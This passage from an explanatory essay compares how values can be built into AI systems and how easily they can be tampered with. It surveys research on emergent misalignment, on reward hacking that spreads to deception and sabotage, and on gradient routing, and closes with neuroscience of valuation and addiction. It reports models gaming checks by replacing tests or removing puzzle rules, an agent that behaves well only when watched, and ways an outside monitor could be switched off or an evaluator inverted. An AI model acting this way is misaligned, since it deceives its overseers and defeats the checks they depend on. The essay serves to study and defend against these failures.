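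A values module that is easy to correct is also easy to invert. The delivery robot's park path, main road and towpath had total scores of 18, 15 and 14, where lower scores are better, so the robot took the towpath. If someone reversed the sign of the total, the same planner would choose the park path.

### When narrow training changes a whole network

A network whose values are spread throughout it has no single line that someone could edit to change them. But changing one habit can affect many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code that users hadn't asked for, without warning them.

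According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the trained model produced insecure code about 80% of the time. It also gave bad answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended violence or suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned in their tests, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. When the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, Nature Asia (2026) reported that it was still unclear how the behaviour spread between tasks.

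In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect with other training data and with reinforcement learning. They found internal features for misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that most strongly controlled the effect. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

Also in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking that models learned in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that such hacking can generalize to deception and research sabotage. This links over-optimization to tampering, because a faulty evaluator could change a model's broader behavior without anyone intending it.

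MacDiarmid and colleagues greatly reduced the spread with inoculation prompting, which adds a training instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, such as a statement that hacking is allowed. They also found that a model could remain misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several such remedies and found that misalignment often persisted in contexts that resembled the bad training data.

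GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when it was asked to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions had a classroom framing.

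Harmless training after the bad training worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate was only about 0.4%, even with the Python format. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that harmless examples help, but it also suggests that ordinary tests can miss the remaining effects of the bad training.

The original effect isn't as large in every model. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 2.1% of the time after training on insecure code in its usual chat format, compared with 0.1% after secure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

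The broadest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the same field as the training data. If a behaviour's rate rises from $r$ to $r'$, its score is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred:

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

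For example, a rise from 10% to 55% gives a score of 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model to 0.001 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and showed no clear relationship to model size. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. The Ministral model also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its score. The Qwen model's apparent resistance may come from the training method, which didn't adjust the parts that combine information across tokens in 48 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

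A change to a network with spread-out values can also be small. Domingues and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of two lists of numbers to one of the network's weight matrices:

$$W' = W + b\,a^\top$$

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) changed models' behaviour without retraining them, by strengthening or weakening individual internal features. They induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Locating a value inside a network can create some of the same risk as a separate module, because it shows people where to intervene.

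In general, further training can weaken the safeguards that earlier training gave a model.

### Confining a behaviour to one region

Gradient routing falls between putting values in a separate module and spreading them throughout the network. Developers train one network but control which part learns from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

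In a simple version, developers reserve a region of the network and label some examples of the behaviour they want to confine there. Let $f(x)$ be 1 for a labelled example and 0 otherwise. With loss $L$ and learning rate $\eta$, the updates are

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{main}} = -\eta\,\big(1-f(x)\big)\,\nabla_{\text{main}} L(x), \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{region}} = -\eta\,\nabla_{\text{region}} L(x)$$

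Labelled examples change only a reserved region of the network, although the whole network helps produce the answer. After training, developers can delete that region, which removes much of the behaviour.

Developers could instead remove the labelled examples from the training data, but the network would still learn from the examples they failed to label. With gradient routing, the region may also absorb much of what the unlabelled examples teach. Once the region can produce the behaviour, these examples cause smaller errors, so the rest of the network learns less from them.

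Cloud and colleagues tested this with an agent that was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainers could see which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they were watching. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when watched but go to a nearby ghost when unwatched. Gradient routing trained a separate module for each destination, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. With trainers watching 5% of the squares, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight.

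Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used an improved version of gradient routing to confine knowledge of biology to one region of a language model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted that region, the model needed 350 steps of further training to recover its performance on biology. A model trained without articles on biology or related fields needed just as many. When they instead used a standard method to suppress the knowledge in a finished model, only 50 steps restored it. Gradient routing made training about 5% less efficient.

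In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked less, but the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

Ward and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by replacing the test that checked its answer, removing one of the puzzle's rules or substituting an easier puzzle. Their monitor detected only replaced tests. When they penalized the model for those, it stopped replacing tests but removed a rule on about 26% of attempts.

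With gradient routing, the monitor's verdicts determined which part of the model learned, not how much reward the model received. Before deletion, the model cheated by replacing tests on up to 38% of attempts. The other two kinds of cheating never became common. Ward and colleagues explain that a model already earning full reward by replacing tests had little to gain from discovering them. After deletion, all three kinds fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

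Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of coding work, half of which involved cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating. When they told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a version trained without routing cheated on about 80%. Without that instruction, most methods produced little cheating, so the test couldn't distinguish well between them. They used one training run per method, and they warn that deletion can remove useful skills or leave some cheating behind.

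*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many blocks for each token. Training on hazardous examples updates only removable blocks. Training on ordinary examples updates the original blocks while the removable ones are switched off, which should make hazardous knowledge already in the original blocks fade.

Gradient routing makes tampering harder only after developers delete the region responsible for the harmful behaviour. Restoring that behaviour in the released model then takes training, because there is no hidden part to switch back on. But someone who obtained the complete network could keep the harmful region and use it. In the grid world, for example, selecting the ghost module instead of the diamond module would presumably send the agent to the ghost.

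### Access, size and detection

The designs differ in who can alter them and in what people could check afterwards.

| Design | Access needed | Size of change | How people could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator consulted at each decision | Its code, settings or connections | One line in the ethical robot | Read the change, or test the scores and actions |
| Values spread through one network | The weights, or a service that trains the model on customers' data | 6,000 examples in the original study, and as little as a rank-1 adapter | Test behaviour in many contexts, or examine internal activity |
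| Outside monitor | Its threshold, rules or connection to the agent | One setting could switch it off | Send test cases that it should block |
| Network with a deleted region | The weights and suitable training data | 350 training steps in the biology experiment | Test for the deleted ability |

An outsider may need less access to change a network than a separate module. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's public service, without access to the weights. A robot's scorer, by contrast, could run on a computer that no customer can reach. When an evaluator shares weights with the agent, the agent's own training can make the evaluator more lenient, even without an intruder.

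A missing monitor can be especially hard to notice because the agent still handles ordinary requests as before. Regular test cases would reveal a lapse like the one that left Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers off for contractors, if the tests took the same route as real traffic.

Engineers can detect an unauthorized edit to any of these systems by comparing the system's cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from a file, with that of an approved copy. A small module has an advantage when someone with permission changes it, because a reviewer can read one altered line of code but can't read a change to billions of weights in the same way. Most of this advantage disappears if the evaluator is itself a large neural network.

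Vanderelst and Winfield consider a stronger check, in which a robot must verify its ethical rules with a secure server or stop working. They expect determined designers and hackers to get around it and conclude that preventing misuse also requires law and regulation.

Behavioural tests would probably expose an inverted scorer quickly, because the delivery robot would head for the park on its first trip. If someone had instead retrained the robot's policy on a mix of careful daytime deliveries and reckless night ones, the robot might pass every test the company ran in daylight.

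## What human and animal brains show

Both sides of the debate appeal to brains. LeCun compares his cost module to the brain structures that produce pain and hunger, while Turner points out that people care about things like brothers and candy, rather than about their own judgements of them. Brains are useful evidence because they already produce capable agents, many of them kind. But neuroscientists disagree about whether brains score options at all when choosing between them.

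### An actor and a critic

Many neuroscientists think that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn in roughly the same way as an actor-critic algorithm. Such an algorithm trains a critic alongside a policy, called the actor. Both learn from a prediction error, which compares what happened with what the critic expected:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the critic's estimates for the old and new states, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The error then adjusts the critic's estimate and the actor's tendency $h$ to repeat the action $a$:

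$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\delta, \qquad h(s,a) \leftarrow h(s,a) + \beta\delta$$

In the usual interpretation, dopamine carries the error signal, the ventral (lower) part of the striatum serves as the critic, and the dorsal (upper) part serves as the actor. The striatum is the main input region of the basal ganglia.

Suppose a light always comes on just before an animal gets two drops of juice. The critic's estimate for the light starts at 0, so the juice produces an error of 2. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the estimate rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Once it is close to 2, the juice produces almost no error, but missing juice produces an error of about −2. Recordings from monkeys in the 1990s fit this pattern. Dopamine cells first fired in response to unexpected juice, later to the signal that predicted it, and fell quiet when the expected juice didn't arrive.

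The actor in this scheme can choose well without storing values. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) gives the example of four actions that earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After learning, the actor's weights for them may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor reliably takes one of the best actions, but its weights don't show that two drops are better than one. The critic can't supply this information either, because it estimates the value of the whole situation, not of each action.

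### Innate drives and learned values

Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain's volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution built. He calls this smaller part the steering subsystem because, among other jobs, it sends the rewards that guide learning elsewhere in the brain. A human brainstem might reward gaining social status, and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts.

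On this account, a person's goals differ from their innate drives. The steering subsystem contains no concept of debt, so the wish to get out of debt has to come from learning.

Innate reactions also have to work in a brain that learns its concepts after birth. A mouse runs away from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. Byrnes argues that genes couldn't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because which cortical cells will come to represent birds isn't fixed in advance. The brainstem therefore processes some visual information itself. Engineers who attach a guardrail to LeCun's changing world model face a similar difficulty. They could copy the brain's solution by giving the delivery robot a simple obstacle detector that doesn't depend on its world model, though it would detect only crude signs of danger.

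Some evidence for the division comes from cell atlases of the mouse brain. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby deep regions have the greatest variety of neurons. They suggest that learning regions grow by repeating a few standard units, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own circuits.

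Cell types alone can't show that one region sends rewards to another. Stimulation gives more direct evidence that these deep regions produce drives. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which activating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous. They also cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus.

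LeCun compares his intrinsic cost to the amygdala, in a passage quoted in Byrnes's critique of the 2022 paper. By Byrnes's account of the brain, the amygdala is a poor match for a module that never learns, and the hypothalamus and brainstem are a better match. Even these can change. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the steering subsystem as relatively static, and Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance can change the strength of its drives. Evolution seems to have fixed many of the rules for changing these drives, while leaving their strengths adjustable.

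### Does the brain score its options?

Many researchers in neuroeconomics, which studies the brain mechanisms of choice, think the brain computes a value for each option when it chooses, though an innate source of reward doesn't imply this. On their view, the brain converts food, money, effort and safety into a common currency and picks the option with the highest value. They often locate this process in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes.

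In recordings from monkeys choosing between two juices, some orbitofrontal neurons track the value of one offer, others the value of the chosen offer, and others which juice the monkey chose. Brain scans of people show similar signals for very different goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes a study in which activity in this part of the brain followed the rate at which people traded money for the chance to see attractive faces.

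Hayden and Niv accept that such signals exist but question what they represent. Animals also pay more attention to a valuable option, move faster for it and are more likely to choose it, and any of these could produce the same recordings. In one early study, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. This looks more like a preference between two options than a value for either. With only three or four options in an experiment, cells that only identify each option can, by chance, seem to rank them.

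Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a single scale, two offers of 0.1 ml of juice should together produce a response similar to that for one offer of 0.2 ml, even if the animal has never seen the combination before. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

They also cite behaviour that is hard to explain if people store the value of each option. In one experiment, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. They then had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing option, although the rewarding one was worth more. This would make sense if they had learned only which option to choose in each pair, because the punishing option had been the right choice in its pair and the rewarding option the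 wrong one. But people who stored values relative to each pair could make the same mistake, so the experiment counts against a single fixed scale more than against stored values in general.

Recordings can't settle whether a signal affects choice, so researchers also disturb the brain and watch what changes. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, offered monkeys two juices, A and B, one after the other. Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, they modelled the choices as

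$$P(\text{choose } B) = \Phi\big(\eta \log \tfrac{q_B}{\rho\, q_A}\big)$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the amounts on offer, and $\Phi$ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. The number $\rho$ is how many drops of B are worth one drop of A to the monkey, and $\eta$ measures how consistently the monkey chooses.

A very weak current during the second offer, when the monkey could first compare the two, lowered $\eta$ and left $\rho$ about the same. The monkey still valued the juices about as before, but it compared them less reliably. For example, if $\rho$ is 2 and the monkey can have one drop of A or three of B, cutting $\eta$ from 4 to 2 lowers its chance of choosing B from about 95% to 79%. The same current during the first offer had no such effect.

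Results from other experiments are mixed. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, reviews studies of monkeys with damage to the region. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that temporarily shutting down one part of the region left economic choices unchanged.

| What researchers did to the orbitofrontal cortex | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
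| Applied a very weak current in monkeys during the second offer | Less consistent choices | Ballesta and colleagues |
| Applied stronger currents in monkeys | Biased choices, as if the offers' values had changed | Ballesta and colleagues |
| Shut it down in mice | Mice fell back on habits, such as repeating their last choice | Ballesta and colleagues |
| Damaged it in monkeys | Normal learning of which objects brought food, but monkeys kept choosing a food they had just eaten their fill of | Barack |
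| Shut down the medial part | No effect on economic choice | *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* |

The monkeys with damage to this region learned normally, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it stores values. Barack describes a rival theory, that the region holds a map of the current task in which value is only one component. But monkeys with extensive damage could still follow an unmarked change of strategy, which is a problem for that theory too. *Economic and social values in the brain* links damage in a neighbouring human region to poor judgement and indecision. Value signals also appear in several other areas, including the striatum and thalamus, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that interfering with these areas can change decisions as well. If the brain does compute values, it doesn't seem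 to do so in a single module.

Sripada (2026) replies most directly to Hayden and Niv in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, arguing that even an actor without stored values depends on a common currency while it learns, because a single reward signal has to combine food, safety and everything else that matters. When two systems in the brain disagree, the brain can also compare the systems instead of the options. In one set of experiments, people planned more carefully when the stakes were higher, but only if careful planning would improve their results. Sripada takes this as evidence that they weighed the benefits of planning against the effort it took.

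Sripada concedes that people who use a simple rule of thumb don't choose directly by value, and Hayden and Niv concede that brains can calculate values when they need to. Much of the remaining dispute is about when the brain uses values. A close parallel is a chatbot trained with a reward model and then deployed without it, so the reward model shapes what the chatbot learns but isn't used when it responds. There is good evidence that reward signals shape animals' learning, but much weaker evidence that animals usually compare options on one scale when they choose.

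### Caring about things

Turner's claim that people care about things, not about their own evaluations, is compatible with either side of this dispute. Byrnes describes a tired person who thinks of getting up to eat candy. The brain's value function adds value for the candy and subtracts value for standing up, and the total determines whether the person gets up. The plan is still about candy, so Turner's claim holds for most human plans, though not for a hedonist's.

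Beren Millidge, a researcher who draws on both neuroscience and machine learning, offers an account of how people come to care about something as abstract as fairness:

1. Rewards for basic needs, such as food, train simple habits.
2. The cortex learns to predict what people say and do, and forms concepts such as fairness because they help it to predict.
3. Praise, blame and the company of words like "good" attach positive or negative feelings to these concepts.
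4. People use the concepts to guide their plans, and thinking in this way becomes a habit.

On this account, human values are mostly learned, largely linguistic concepts with loose ties to simpler drives. These values are spread across concepts, feelings and habits of thought, which can become inconsistent. For example, someone may go on judging people by the rules of a religion they have left. Millidge calls the proposal speculative, and he and Byrnes disagree about what to study. Byrnes concentrates on the innate circuits, while Millidge thinks the values people would want in an AI come mainly from culture.

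Millidge's account explains why people's values are often inconsistent and can change after a conversation. It also implies that values without a central scorer can still be manipulated, because feelings about one concept can spread to others that people often meet alongside it. A propagandist can make a policy attractive just by repeatedly mentioning it together with things the audience already likes.

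### Addiction and avoidance

Addiction is the clearest case of the brain's evaluative system being exploited. Chen and Macosko describe addictive drugs and processed sugar as hijacking drives that evolved in a different environment. The learning system then works efficiently towards the wrong goal.

A model that David Redish published in 2004 shows how this could happen. In ordinary learning, the prediction error shrinks as the critic's estimate becomes accurate. Redish supposed that a drug raises dopamine directly by an amount $D$, however well the critic predicted its effects:

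$$\delta = \max\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + D,\; D\big)$$

The error then never falls below $D$. If $D$ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the estimate rises by at least 0.5 with every dose and passes 10 within about 20 doses, while the estimate for two drops of juice stops at 2. The model leaves out withdrawal, stress and much else, but it shows how corrupting the learning signal can mislead both the critic and the actor. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is closer to reward tampering than to a planner discovering a mistake by chance.

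Yet most people don't seek out heroin, even though they know it would feel good. Byrnes gives himself as an example. One explanation is that a critic learns mainly from experience, and Byrnes has never tried heroin. Another is that people judge the future by their present values, like the robot that refuses to rewrite its reward function. Someone who cares about their children can predict that addiction would make them a worse parent, which makes the drug unattractive.

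This is good evidence that an agent can understand how to exploit its own evaluator and choose not to. It supports Turner's view that a reflective agent has reasons to avoid fooling itself. But a person's values protect them best before the first dose. Once the drug has changed what they want, their new desires conflict with those values, and many people who want to stop can't. An agent that finds a loophole by accident during training, as the film-making AI does, might never get the chance to refuse.

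People also know about heroin because others have told them. In Millidge's terms, the word has strong negative associations even for someone who has never seen the drug. Nobody could warn an AI about a weakness in its reward system that no one had found.

### What designers can borrow

A brain can have separate sources of reward even though the values they produce are spread widely across it. Hunger and pain seem to start in specialized circuits, while a person's loyalty to a friend probably depends on memories, concepts and habits throughout the brain. A developer could keep a robot's reward rules in a small, readable module and still not know what the trained network had learned to value, just as knowing the human instincts isn't enough to predict someone's politics.

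Designers can't assume that a brain-like AI would be kind. Byrnes points out that some people with very little compassion are highly intelligent and make elaborate plans, so intelligence doesn't seem to require the usual social instincts. An AI could have a critic, a world model and curiosity without any equivalent of guilt or sympathy.

Human limitations may also act as safeguards. Millidge observes that people plan slowly, a few steps at a time, and rarely pursue any one aim very hard. This may partly explain why inconsistent values do only limited damage in most people's lives. A delivery robot with equally imperfect values might lack these safeguards, since it could compare millions of routes in the time a human courier takes to consider two.
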